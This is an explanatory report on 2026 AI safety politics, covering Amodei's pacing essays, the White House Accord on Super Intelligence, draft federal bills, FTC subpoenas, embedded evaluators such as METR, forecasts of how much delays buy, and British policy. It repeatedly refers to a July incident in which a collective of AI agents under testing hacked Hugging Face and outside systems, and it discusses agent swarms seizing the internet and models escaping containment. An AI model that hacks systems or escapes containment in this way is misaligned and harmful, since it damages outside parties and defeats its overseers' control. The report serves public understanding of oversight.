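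One senior Democrat on a committee told Solender anonymously that Coxon was wrong, and that people who bring extreme predictions to Congress usually undermine their credibility. If many legislators think this way, executives had a practical reason to talk to them about biological weapons and competition with China instead of extinction. The same Democrat supported a select committee, saying it would be "a waste" for other members' staff to study AI at length when the panel could do it.

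Mike Johnson, the Republican Speaker of the House, controlled what came to a vote. The House had only four more days in session before the election, and Johnson planned to use some of that time on a narrow bill about data centres. He gave no sign of wanting a broader one. Many Democrats were already talking about 2027. Greg Landsman, an Ohio Democrat, complained that "everyone, including the industry, wants to be regulated" and that Johnson did not care. Landsman was exaggerating about the industry, since neither Meta nor Nvidia was asking for new rules.

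### "We Must Pace the Frontier"

On 12 September, four days after Coxon's post, Amodei published a 3,800-word essay, "We Must Pace the Frontier". He asked AI companies to increase their models' capabilities more slowly, without halting training, and to use the extra time to make the models safe.

Amodei gives two reasons for changing his mind. The first is that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since about that summer, mainly because AI systems were doing more of the work of building their successors. He feared that if this continued unchecked, it could outrun people's ability to understand and control the results. The second is the attack on Hugging Face. He thought every frontier company should behave as if its own agents had done it, rather than treat it as OpenAI's problem alone.

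He forecasts that a swarm of agents might seize the internet if they were as badly aligned as those in July but had the abilities that AI might have in 6 to 12 months, which would put the danger between March and September 2027. The damage he describes, hundreds of billions of dollars, would be catastrophic but not existential, though he expects the possible damage to keep growing after that.

This is an unusually specific prediction for a chief executive to make about his own industry, and it depends on two assumptions. The first is that capabilities keep rising about as fast as they did over the summer, which Amodei could judge better than almost anyone outside Anthropic. The second is that alignment doesn't improve much in the meantime, which is harder to assess because the July attack gave every developer a strong reason to work on this fault. Amodei also calls the July agents a "fanatically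 devoted collective", although about 500 of the roughly 1,200 agents in communication with one another never joined the attack.

His plan has three steps, which he says companies and governments need not take strictly in order:

1. **Embedded evaluators.** Each frontier company gives outsiders, such as METR, continuing access like an employee's. They check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents and help to assess the alignment of the training process as well as of finished models. Anthropic committed itself to this step at once and asked governments to require it of the others.
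2. **Coordination among democracies.** Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to "the rate of unchecked AI progress". Amodei wants government support for this because competition law makes some of it risky.
3. **Coordination with authoritarian states.** The United States and other democracies try to reach agreements with governments such as China's, while taking seriously how hard it is to verify that everyone complies.

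The step Anthropic took alone would not directly slow anything. Evaluators can confirm that a company is keeping to an agreed pace, but the pace is not agreed until the second step.

#### The limit set by China

Amodei accepts that democracies can slow down only so much on their own. He argues that if American companies delay by more than their lead over Chinese companies, Chinese projects will overtake them and create a serious risk to national security.

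Suppose, for illustration, that the American lead is nine months. A six-month delay would cut it to three months. A one-year delay would put the Americans three months behind, unless China also slowed down or tighter controls on chip exports held it back.

Amodei hopes to gain "an extra year or two" for alignment research before models reach critical levels of capability. If the American lead is shorter than that, his second step cannot provide the time, and the plan needs the third, the step he was least sure anyone could achieve. He also writes that coordinated pacing would not sacrifice the American lead, but it would use up part of it, since the lead shrinks if the United States slows down and its rival does not.

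#### Why not in 2023

Amodei did not sign the pause letter of March 2023, and he still thinks a pause made little sense then. He questions what anyone would have done with the extra time. The models of 2023, he writes, could not act coherently in the world or deceive people to any significant degree, so studying their alignment would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He calls current models "an almost endless gold mine of insight" into what can go wrong.

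That is a good argument about laboratory research, but time has other uses. Amodei also writes that more time for public deliberation "is surely a good thing", which was just as true in 2023. Governments could have used a delay to train evaluators, write laws and work out how to verify an international agreement. Anthropic still described the evaluators' profession as immature in June 2026. Amodei told the Senate in July 2023 that a slowdown caused by strict safety standards might be necessary, so he did not oppose every kind of delay even then.

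### What Musk, Altman and Hassabis endorsed

According to Berkowitz's timeline, Amodei's essay appeared at 10 a.m. Eastern time. An hour later Musk quoted it on X and wrote, "Dario is right." At 12.30 p.m. Altman wrote, "I agree with Dario that we need to pace the frontier." Hassabis, who chairs Google DeepMind, replied at 7 p.m. that the essay "points towards the right path forward" but that its details needed working through.

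| | What he endorsed | What he left out |
|---|---|---|
| Musk | Amodei's argument, without saying which part | Any step that his own company would take |
| Altman | The goal of pacing | Embedded evaluators, and how much to slow down |
| Hassabis | The direction of the plan | Which details he would change, and any commitment by Google |

None of these replies contains a promise to admit embedded evaluators, the one step each company could have taken that day without waiting for anyone else. Of the three, only Hassabis expressed a reservation, and he did not run Google's parent company, Alphabet. Berkowitz's account does not include Alphabet's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, among those who replied that Saturday.

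Musk had signed the 2023 pause letter, but he had more to lose by supporting a slowdown in 2026 because he now had his own frontier developer. Berkowitz overlooked the letter when he expressed surprise at Musk's support and wrote that Musk had "pointedly" stayed out of earlier industry-wide calls for a slowdown. In an interview released that Saturday, Altman said that OpenAI would not sell shares to the public in 2026 because it had too much safety work to do.

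Berkowitz suggested that publicly putting safety ahead of growth might be the industry's only way to avoid a crackdown on someone else's terms. The dates give this some support, since the essay appeared four days after Coxon's post and while Sanders was preparing his ban. But the idea did not come from the panic in Congress. In June, Anthropic had called for a way to pause AI worldwide, and in July both Amodei and OpenAI had backed the employees' statement on pacing. The panic may explain why three rivals answered within nine hours.

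### Sacks's dare and Trump's answer

David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, spent the Saturday arguing that a slowdown would let China catch up. Late that night he dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down voluntarily. If they did not, he wrote, everyone would know that their call was "just another bid for regulatory capture" or an "election-season psyop".

Sacks's conclusion does not follow, though the dare is awkward for anyone who predicts disaster within a year. A company may sincerely fear the race and still think that stopping alone would only hand the lead to someone less careful. Coxon found this reasoning among his colleagues. Slowing down together was also legally risky, and the consumers' antitrust lawsuit followed six days after the dare.

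Trump was more dismissive, and on 14 September he called efforts to limit AI a "conspiracy", ABC News reported. He was at odds with much of the public. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll from 17 to 20 September, 73 per cent of respondents worried that AI companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm to society, and 55 per cent thought it would be good to slow AI development, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). The poll followed two weeks of alarming news, so some of that worry may fade.

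From the other side, Dave Karpf objected to letting the industry set its own pace at all. In *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026), a newsletter introducing his longer article, he agreed with Amodei that commercial incentives could produce a race to the bottom. But he pointed out that Amodei, though very worried about this, was not worried enough to delay Anthropic's sale of shares.

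### The White House Accord on Super Intelligence

On 29 September Trump hosted technology executives, including Amodei, at a private lunch. Afterwards he took questions on the White House driveway for about half an hour with the chief executives lined up behind him, and published the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which he and they had signed. The accord is one page of text and one page of signatures.

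*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists the six companies' signatories as Pichai for Google, Amodei for Anthropic, Zuckerberg for Meta, Huang for Nvidia, Musk for xAI and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Altman was giving a speech at an OpenAI product launch that day. Some reports call Musk's company SpaceX. Trump also signed the accord. Microsoft and Amazon, which had both made safety commitments at the White House in 2023, did not.

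Under the Accord, companies that train and deploy frontier models should set up four layers of control:

1. Internal controls monitor what models can do and how well aligned they are, during training as well as after release. They cover cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and companies should make sure that their models do not "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways".
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems found.
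3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls are working.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors receives reports from all of these people and makes sure that the company deals with what they find.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to establish standards and best practices. The text says it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into laws or regulations, but the signatories committed to them regardless.

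The Accord's layers closely resemble the way large American companies check their accounts, with internal controls, outside auditors and an independent audit committee. In 2002, after Enron's collapse, Congress made much of that system mandatory and set criminal penalties for executives who make false certifications. The Accord has no such penalties and creates no legal duty, although Trump compared it to a constitution.

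A company's broken pledge could still be used against it in court. California's lawsuit against OpenAI, filed in November, alleges among other things that the company misled the public about its safeguards, and a signed public pledge would give lawyers more evidence to cite. But they would have to show that the company broke the pledge, which is difficult because the text does not define a working control.

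#### The order that renamed AI

The same day, Trump signed a separate executive order telling federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence", or "SI", in place of "artificial intelligence" in official documents and communications, as Compton (2026) reported in *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'*. His science adviser had 60 days to draft a legal definition, according to *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'* (Stanciuc, 2026). Existing legal definitions stay as they are for now, notes the lawyer Jennifer Dickey in *AI by any other name?*

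The order adds no safety rules, but it could confuse the debate about them. Researchers use "superintelligence" only for systems far beyond human ability, while the government's new term "super intelligence" also covers a customer-service chatbot. Under the government's usage, Sanders's plan to "ban superintelligence altogether" would outlaw the whole industry. A careful bill would avoid this by defining its own terms.

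### The Accord beside Amodei's plan

| Amodei's plan | The Accord |
|---|---|
| **Step 1:** Outside evaluators with continuing, employee-like access | An independent auditor or evaluator, with no set level of access |
| They check the company's safety practices and commitments | The auditor assesses whether the company's own controls work |
| They assess the alignment of training as well as of finished models | Internal controls cover both; the auditor checks the controls |
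| They report incidents | The auditor reports to a committee of the company's board |
| Governments require all of this of every frontier company | Six companies volunteer |
| **Step 2:** Common safety standards | Regular meetings to establish standards and best practices |
| Limits on the rate of unchecked progress | None |
| Government support for coordination that is legally difficult | Trump's signature, but no protection from competition law |
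| **Step 3:** Talks with authoritarian governments | None |

The Accord most closely matches the plan's first step and the milder half of its second. It leaves out pacing, which was the plan's purpose. A company could satisfy all four layers and still develop models as fast as before, as long as its controls kept up.

The lack of antitrust protection may not matter much for what the companies agreed to, because meetings about how to audit a model are very different from an agreement to delay one. If the companies began to discuss release dates, the president's signature would not protect them, because he cannot suspend the Sherman Act by signing a pledge.

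### Whether the Accord was worth signing

Amodei told reporters that the Accord was only "a start". Sacks said on X that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety thanks to Trump's leadership. In *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, Basu (2026) took Sacks to mean that the job was done, and summed up the terms as "press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves". Trump praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing", but said he was considering a 10-person board to police the safety of AI tools.

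The Accord has more merit than its short length suggests. Zuckerberg and Huang had shown no interest in Amodei's plan, yet both signed the Accord, which calls for outside auditors. It also applies to models in training, whereas much of that summer's draft legislation applied only once a developer had made a model available to others. OpenAI was still testing the agents that attacked Hugging Face, so on paper the Accord covers that incident, the most alarming of the year, better than those bills did. A binding federal law was also unlikely before the November election, because the House had been due to start a six-week recess in mid-September.

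The fourth layer also addresses a real problem. During Altman's speech that day, *The New York Times* reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. Another internal team would not have helped if the same executives had ignored it too, but directors who heard from the team directly might have intervened. Their power depends on the company, though. Zuckerberg controls most of the votes at Meta, so its independent directors can advise him but could hardly overrule him.

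The Accord provides for less disclosure than the voluntary commitments of 2023, in which companies promised to publish what their models could and could not do. None of its four layers includes a report to the public or the government, so outsiders may never learn what an auditor found. The companies also choose and pay their auditors, which was one of Karpf's objections to Amodei's evaluators.

The Accord originally had no deadlines either. The White House published some on 3 December, after the six companies met a federal task force led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists them. By 31 December, each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for its technical controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those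 controls, and should "aim" to hold a first compliance review by an independent committee of its board. The auditors will therefore start up to a month before there are standards to audit against, and have no deadline for finishing.

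## Draft laws, investigations and a delayed model, October to December 2026

On 16 October 2026, seventeen days after six companies signed the White House Accord, Politico published a draft federal AI safety bill that Anthropic had been circulating privately in Congress. Outsiders could compare the company's public requests with the legal text it was showing legislators. Some of the strongest supporters of strict oversight were furious.

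### The bill already before the House

Congress already had a bill on the same subject, the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925). Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced it on 23 July with five cosponsors, including Scott Franklin, a Florida Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). The sponsors took it from their broader Great American AI Act (Baeza Garcia, *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*, 2026).

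The act would give larger developers heavier duties, including publishing information about each model, managing catastrophic risks under a written framework, reporting incidents and submitting to independent audits. It would also replace state rules on these subjects with national ones.

Safety advocates had not always liked this approach. When Obernolte and Trahan released their discussion draft in June, one safety group thought it did too little about the "dangers of advanced AI", according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). After seeing Anthropic's version, some critics described the FRONTIER Act as the stronger bill.

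### What Anthropic's draft would have done

Both bills would have outside evaluators assess developers for catastrophic risk. They would also override the frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois, but leave alone state laws on matters such as child safety. Hashim (2026) compared the two bills in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* and found Anthropic's weaker on the points that matter most.

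The FRONTIER Act would set standards for evaluators and license them, whereas Anthropic's draft would let evaluators certify themselves. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, predicted that evaluators would compete to sell "the least bothersome audits available at the lowest possible price point". Anthropic had itself warned in June that companies might seek out lenient evaluators.

To block a model, the Commerce Department would have to petition a federal court and make its own detailed case, independent of any evaluator's findings. The judge would decide every question without deferring to the department or the evaluators. The government would have to show that the model posed an imminent risk of killing or injuring more than 50 people or causing over $1 billion in damage, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Pitches AI Safety Bill to Lawmakers* (2026).

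Those numbers are close to the ones in state bills, but the word "imminently" makes the test much harder to meet. Suppose officials believed that a model had a one in ten chance of causing a million deaths within the next three years. The expected toll would be 100,000, yet a judge might well find that the harm was not imminent. A model about to injure 51 people would clearly meet the test. Most of the dangers Dario Amodei writes about resemble the first case.

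Hashim praised the draft's provisions on company security and noted that it covered automated AI research and models escaping containment. Its containment provisions addressed the gap that the Hugging Face attack had exposed in the FRONTIER Act's deployment rules.

### The critics and Anthropic's answer

Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, said the bill made him "viscerally angry". He pointed out that it would require a judge to consider the harm that blocking a model would do to its developer, its users and the public, but not the harm of leaving it available. The draft would also stop state legislatures and courts from suspending a model on grounds of catastrophic risk. Calvin concluded that the bill would probably make a court order against a dangerous model harder to get than under existing law.

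Nat Purser of AVERI, which works on AI auditing, objected that the draft would never let the Commerce Department set standards for evaluators or define a safe model, so any tightening of the rules would need another act of Congress. This restriction is odd in a bill from Anthropic, which had warned in 2025 against fixing test standards in law.

Hashim and the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz both thought Anthropic was mainly protecting itself from the government. It had reason to, after its dispute with the Pentagon and the export controls of June. Fear of another such order would explain why Anthropic wanted a court to decide. It doesn't explain as well why evaluators should certify themselves, since that lowers the cost of an audit considerably but does little to protect a developer from a hostile president.

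Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, replied that the draft, which the company had shared with a few congressional offices, put the June proposal into legislative language. He said it did not contain everything Anthropic wanted, partly because the ideas about pacing were so new that the company was still working out whether they could become law. He conceded that the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and promised to revise it, according to *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026).

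In *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, Mowshowitz (2026) was not satisfied. He accepted that a company never puts everything it wants into a draft, but thought the draft it circulates shows what it would settle for.

Cimino's answer also conflicts with the condition Anthropic set in June, that Congress should override state laws only with a law at least as strong as Anthropic's own proposal, and then only in a "surgical" way. The October draft did not meet that condition because it dropped the proposal's check on evaluators' qualifications and added a much harder test for blocking a model.

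### The Federal Trade Commission

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) used existing law to investigate the companies. CBS News reported in mid-October that the commission had confirmed sending subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI in an investigation, begun that summer, into possible consumer protection violations. It reportedly wanted documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Later that month, according to Axios, the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic executives and said that people at other AI companies had received similar demands.

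The commission was using its long-standing power over "unfair or deceptive" business practices. A practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable customers about something that matters to their choices. A company's promise that its model has strong safeguards could therefore become evidence against it if it knew the safeguards did not work. Unfairness concerns serious harm that customers cannot reasonably avoid and that the benefits do not outweigh, so a company can break the law without having promised anything.

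This gives companies a reason to say less about safety, much as California's SB 53 gives them a reason to write vague frameworks. But the unfairness rule limits how much a company gains by keeping quiet. In a first case, the commission can usually order a company to change its practices but cannot fine it, and fines follow if the company breaks the order.

Anthropic might have suspected retaliation after the year's disputes, though the subpoena to OpenAI and the demands to people at other companies make that less likely without ruling it out. Anthropic said the investigation could bring significant costs and force changes to the design of its models. The agency was asking about customers, not the extinction risk that had led AI executives to ask for oversight.

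### Outside evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI

Amodei had promised in September to let evaluators work inside Anthropic. On 15 October the company announced that it had given employee-like access to six people from METR, the evaluation group that helped investigate the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI announced agreements with four outside assessors about a month later.

| | METR at Anthropic | OpenAI's assessors |
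|---|---|---|
| Who they are | Six METR staff | Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire |
| Access | Similar to an employee's | Within a scope agreed with each group |
| Right to publish | Anthropic cannot veto a report | They publish independently |
| What the company can hold back | Narrow redactions | Confidential information; it can also ask for a delay |

Anthropic's arrangement is closer to the bank supervision that Amodei took as his model, because an examiner who can look anywhere may find problems that an agreed scope would miss. OpenAI's arrangement has the advantage of using several groups with different skills. In October, Anthropic's other evaluators had less access and narrower publication rights than METR. CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) lists SecureBio and Accenture alongside METR as evaluators embedded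 in the company.

METR used its right to publish in early November. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and that much of the increase in speed came from AI's help, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). METR also said that Anthropic's August risk report had understated the acceleration.

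Anthropic would hardly have allowed that last finding if it had controlled the report, so METR's independence was real. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR considered most informative, arguing that it could help other developers go faster. That concern is fair, since publishing ways to speed up AI research would defeat the purpose of slowing down. The redactions also mean that readers have to trust METR's judgement. A law could let a government examiner read the full version, so that the evidence stayed secret but a private group was not the only outside check.

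### The November election

Democrats won the House of Representatives in the midterm elections on 3 November. According to CyberScoop, a broad voter backlash against AI, data centres and Silicon Valley's political influence helped define the election. Hakeem Jeffries, the party's House leader, had said in September that regulating AI would be a top priority for a Democratic majority.

From January, Mike Johnson will no longer decide which AI bills reach the House floor. Democrats will be able to hold hearings, issue subpoenas and pass bills in the House without Republican votes. They will still need the Senate and either Donald Trump's signature or enough votes to override his veto to make a law. That favours a bill with Republican sponsors, such as the FRONTIER Act, over Bernie Sanders's plan to ban superintelligence.

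Jeffries promised to give the subject attention but did not commit to supporting a particular bill. Democrats also have to decide whether a federal law should override state laws, and the governors of all three states with frontier AI laws are Democrats who signed those laws.

### "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"

By late November, former allies were putting pressure on Anthropic. On 19 November, the day its shares began trading, more than 100 protesters gathered outside its San Francisco headquarters to demand a ban on recursive self-improvement. Jacob Coxon, who had resigned from the company in September, spoke to them. Days earlier, a coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety had declared that Anthropic was not a safe AI laboratory (Nolan 2026, *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*).

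On 30 November Amodei published a second essay on pacing. It outlines a federal law for companies at or near the frontier, built on five principles:

1. Developers would assess the risks each time they begin training a new frontier model or using it internally, and would publicly disclose serious incidents.
2. Government agencies, or outside groups that they license, would test and audit models. The government could block releases, internal use and training if the risk to the public was unacceptable.
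3. Every frontier company would have to admit embedded evaluators.
4. A company would have to wait before using a much more capable model to improve the models that come after it.
5. The government would limit the pace of frontier development as a whole.

On the fourth, Amodei objects to treating recursive self-improvement as something a company either does or does not do. Anthropic has for years used its models to write code that filters data and to make calculations on its chips more efficient, which he does not find alarming. He wants to prevent "full" self-improvement, in which a model builds its successor, which builds its own, without people understanding or intervening.

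He proposes separating the two with a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days, which a qualified agency could lengthen substantially. Under a 60-day rule, a company that finished a model on 1 January 2027 could not use it to make its successors more capable until 2 March. The rule would apply only to models with "significantly greater capabilities", so a developer might avoid it by making many small improvements, none of them significant alone, and using each one immediately.

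Amodei considers two methods for the fifth principle. One is to cap the computing power that companies devote to AI research and development. The other is to block models that reach certain capability levels until their safety and security have improved to match. He is more enthusiastic about the second because it rewards companies for making their models safer. CyberScoop reports that he suggested a federal body, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, could decide when a pause is warranted.

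A compute cap would be easier to enforce because an auditor can measure how a company uses its chips. Under a rule on safeguards, officials would have to judge whether those safeguards had kept up with a model's abilities, and Anthropic itself has long argued that the science of testing is immature.

#### Federal law as a floor

Amodei now wants any federal law to be "primarily" a floor, with states free to go further in most areas, as Lotz reported. Amodei also writes that obeying the law should not protect a company from lawsuits, and that developers should remain responsible for harm they cause by failing to take reasonable care. Mowshowitz, who had condemned the October draft, strongly agreed on both points in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026).

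| | Anthropic's June proposal | Its October draft | Amodei's November essay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluators | An agency could act if one was unqualified | They certify themselves | Government agencies, or groups they license |
| Grounds for blocking a model | A listed failing, such as a finding of significant catastrophic risk | An imminent risk of over 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage | An unacceptable risk to the public |
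| Who decides | An agency, or a court if legislators preferred | A federal court | The government, through a defined administrative process |
| State laws on frontier AI | Overridden only by a federal law at least as strong as the proposal | Overridden | States mostly free to go further |

The essay appeared 45 days after Politico published the October draft and is stricter in every row. Criticism may have changed Anthropic's position, or Amodei may always have wanted more than his lobbyists thought they could get. An essay is also easier to write than a bill because it can leave "unacceptable" and "most areas" undefined, while a statute would have to define them or let an agency do so. The revised bill that Cimino promised will be better evidence of what the company is asking legislators to pass.

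### What Anthropic did without a law

Amodei paired these requests with steps that Anthropic was taking on its own. He calls these steps experiments, not permanent commitments (Parekh, 2026, *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0', a Speed Limit on AI Building AI*).

- Anthropic delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, mainly to protect the model's weights better and improve its alignment. Amodei said that no incident had prompted this, and that the delay would last longer if the company was not satisfied by January.
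- For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, staff will not use it for research meant to make future models more capable. They can still use it for safety and security work.
- The company paused the general release of new frontier models until its misuse classifiers, the programs that detect dangerous requests, improve. It also delayed the full internal use of one model.
- It moved dozens of technical staff from the teams that build its models to safety and security work, and was moving more than 100 others, including several senior leaders.

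*Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic had found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems.

The 14-day wait is less than a quarter of the shortest period Amodei wants to impose by law. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026) presents the short wait as a sign of the pressure on AI companies to keep pace with one another, which is the most natural reading. The wait also fits his argument that a company can hold back only a little until the law binds its rivals. Those rivals were not obviously slowing down. The day before the essay appeared, Google DeepMind credited self-improvement for a leap in its Gemini models, according to Constantin.

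ABC News reported that Anthropic's shares rose 15.9 per cent on the day of the announcement, to $106.45. Rumours that the company had found a way to break encryption had spread over the weekend, so the rise is poor evidence of what investors thought of the delay alone, though it does weaken any claim that they punished Anthropic for caution.

A commenter on StanislavKrym's LessWrong post *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) wondered whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining other models and would have spent the next few weeks on later stages of training anyway. The public cannot check this, but METR's staff inside the company may be able to, so the delay is a useful early test of what embedded evaluators can confirm.

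### How much time the delay buys

Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that Daniel Kokotajlo founded after leaving OpenAI, estimated that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*).

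The group uses a computer model of how AI speeds up the research that produces better AI. The group uses it to compare when AI would reach a given milestone with and without a policy. Because many inputs are uncertain, the model gives a wide range of answers, and the group publishes the middle one.

The estimate is low because Anthropic delayed one training run but did not stop its research. Its staff and existing models can spend those six weeks finding better methods that will benefit the next model. Losing 2.5 days out of 42 is equivalent to progress continuing at about 94 per cent of its normal speed. Lifland thinks the estimate is slightly too low.

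The same approach gives much larger figures for rules that apply to every new AI model. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses a separate run of the group's model to estimate when superintelligence (ASI) would arrive. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026), another proposal from the AI Futures Project, estimates the effect of capping the share of computing power that companies use to make AI more capable.

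| Measure | What it would delay | Estimated delay | Estimate by |
|---|---|---|---|
| One six-week delay in pretraining | Dangerous capabilities | 2 to 3 days | Lifland |
| 14-day wait for every model | Full automation of AI research | About 2 weeks | Lifland |
| 14-day wait for every model | Superintelligence | 37 days | Gould and Bostock |
| 60- to 90-day wait for every model | Full automation of AI research | About 2 months | Lifland |
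| 60-day wait for every model | Superintelligence | 126 days | Gould and Bostock |
| 15 per cent cap on computing for capability research | The "intelligence explosion", when AI rapidly improves itself | About a year | Larsen and Dean |

A wait that applies to each new model can delay superintelligence by more than the length of a single wait. Each model starts helping with research later, so its successor arrives later, and the delays add up. The effect is still modest, because research continues during each wait with the best model already in use, which is only slightly less capable.

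These estimates come from one family of models, so their agreement does not confirm them. Nobody has yet seen AI fully automate AI research, and a mistake about how strongly better models speed it up would change every row. Lifland also assumed, generously, that the 60- to 90-day rule would start in January 2027 and cover even small improvements. The group favours a much longer pause than Amodei does, but it called his 14-day wait "non-negligible", so it does not seem to have set out to belittle him.

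If the estimates are roughly right, Amodei's specific proposals fall well short of his goal. In September he hoped pacing would give researchers "an extra year or two", but his waiting period would provide about four months. His fifth principle might provide the rest, though it has no numbers yet. Lifland thinks that even two years would be far too little to align superintelligence with high confidence, and that the United States should pause AI research as soon as possible while it tries to negotiate with China.

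Counting days is less useful for judging how Anthropic used the six weeks. Anthropic said the delay was meant to make its next model harder to steal and better aligned. Delaying dangerous capabilities by two days could still be worthwhile if it prevented the theft of the model's weights, and a year's delay would achieve little if nobody used it to improve safety. Anthropic has reported how many security issues it fixed, but not how serious they were or how much the model's alignment has improved.

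### Washington in the first week of December

The timetable the White House published on 3 December followed the Accord rather than Amodei's essay. It includes no waiting period, no limit on the pace of development and no penalty for missing a date. Any federal limit on pace will therefore have to come from Congress. The new House first meets in January, the month Anthropic plans to begin training its delayed model.

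## Responses outside the United States, 2023 to 2026

The executives who asked Congress for oversight also took their warnings abroad. On 24 May 2023, eight days after Altman's first Senate hearing, Sam Altman, Dario Amodei and Demis Hassabis met Rishi Sunak, then Britain's prime minister, at Downing Street.

### Britain: an institute but no law

The UK government's *PM meeting with leading CEOs in AI* (2023) says the four men discussed risks ranging "from disinformation and national security, to existential threats". The companies described voluntary precautions and agreed to work with a new government taskforce, which had £100 million in initial funding. Altman had just asked the US Senate for a licensing agency, but the joint statement does not mention licensing. Britain had decided in March 2023 to leave AI to its existing regulators.

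In October Sunak said he would not "rush to regulate", because nobody could write sensible laws for something they did not yet understand. He wanted the state to hire its own experts first, and to bring other governments together.

He did both at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November, where 28 countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union agreed on a declaration. *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), published by the UK government, warns of "serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional" and of problems in keeping AI aligned with what people intend, but does not mention extinction. It says frontier developers have a "particularly strong responsibility" for safety but only encourages them to be open about their plans, and it leaves each country free to regulate lightly.

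The more practical result was an agreement on testing. Until then only the companies had tested their models for safety, and Sunak (2023) said in *Prime Minister's speech at the AI Safety Summit* that "that must change". Several companies and a group of like-minded governments, which did not include China, agreed to work together on testing models before release. A new AI Safety Institute would do this testing for Britain. Yoshua Bengio would lead an international report on the science, modelled on the UN's climate panel.

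The deal had no legal force, and the companies were slow to honour it. Politico reported in April 2024 that most of the leading developers had not given the institute access to models before release. Jack Clark of Anthropic told Politico that such testing was a nice idea but very difficult to implement. By the end of the year, however, the institute and its American counterpart had examined new models from Anthropic and OpenAI before release.

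Labour came to power in Britain in July 2024 having promised binding rules for the handful of companies that develop the most powerful AI models. The new government repeated the promise more vaguely in its first legislative programme, but then produced no bill. *The Guardian* reported in February 2025 that ministers were delaying legislation partly to stay in line with the Trump administration.

That same month the government renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. It would focus on weapons, cyberattacks and serious crime, not bias or freedom of speech. Fears of a retreat from safety had some basis, but the new remit was closer to the executives' warnings than the old one, and the institute kept its researchers working on loss of control. The same day, the government announced an agreement with Anthropic to explore using Claude in public services, which made it a potential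 customer of a company whose models it was testing.

#### The autumn of 2026

Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, answered the September warnings in a speech on 12 October. He said the public had heard "extraordinary predictions from both companies and employees" and that the government took them extremely seriously. He said Parliament's early laws to protect children in factories had achieved little until 1833, when the state appointed inspectors to enforce them, starting with four for thousands of mills. "We will legislate wherever necessary," he said (Narayan (2026), in *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*).

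The measures published that day were more tentative. According to the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026), the government would use frontier AI to find flaws in its own systems, after two pilots had helped fix more than a thousand such flaws. It would also consider how to deal with loss of control under its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, and how companies might report serious incidents and near misses. That bill is meant to protect essential services such as hospitals and utilities, so its duties would probably fall more on the victims of a runaway agent than on the agent's developer.

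Narayan, a British minister, advised developers, "if you cannot adequately control the risks, do not release the system". California's SB 1047 would have made that a legal duty, but it was vetoed.

*UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) described a British government that could not agree on how far rules should go or which risks they should address. According to *The UK's AI Security Institute* (Taylor, 2026), the institute keeps Britain informed about what American and Chinese developers are doing, but its position is becoming more delicate as demands for regulation grow. Companies show the institute unreleased models voluntarily, and a company facing a strict British law might stop doing so.

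In *Guardrails for growth*, published on 18 November 2026, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee found that Britain still had no legislative framework for frontier AI. The committee, 7 of whose 11 MPs belong to the governing party, thought this arrangement was no longer good enough. It pointed out that the institute is not a regulator, and that voluntary cooperation guarantees neither access to a new model nor any action when the institute and a company disagree about its safety.

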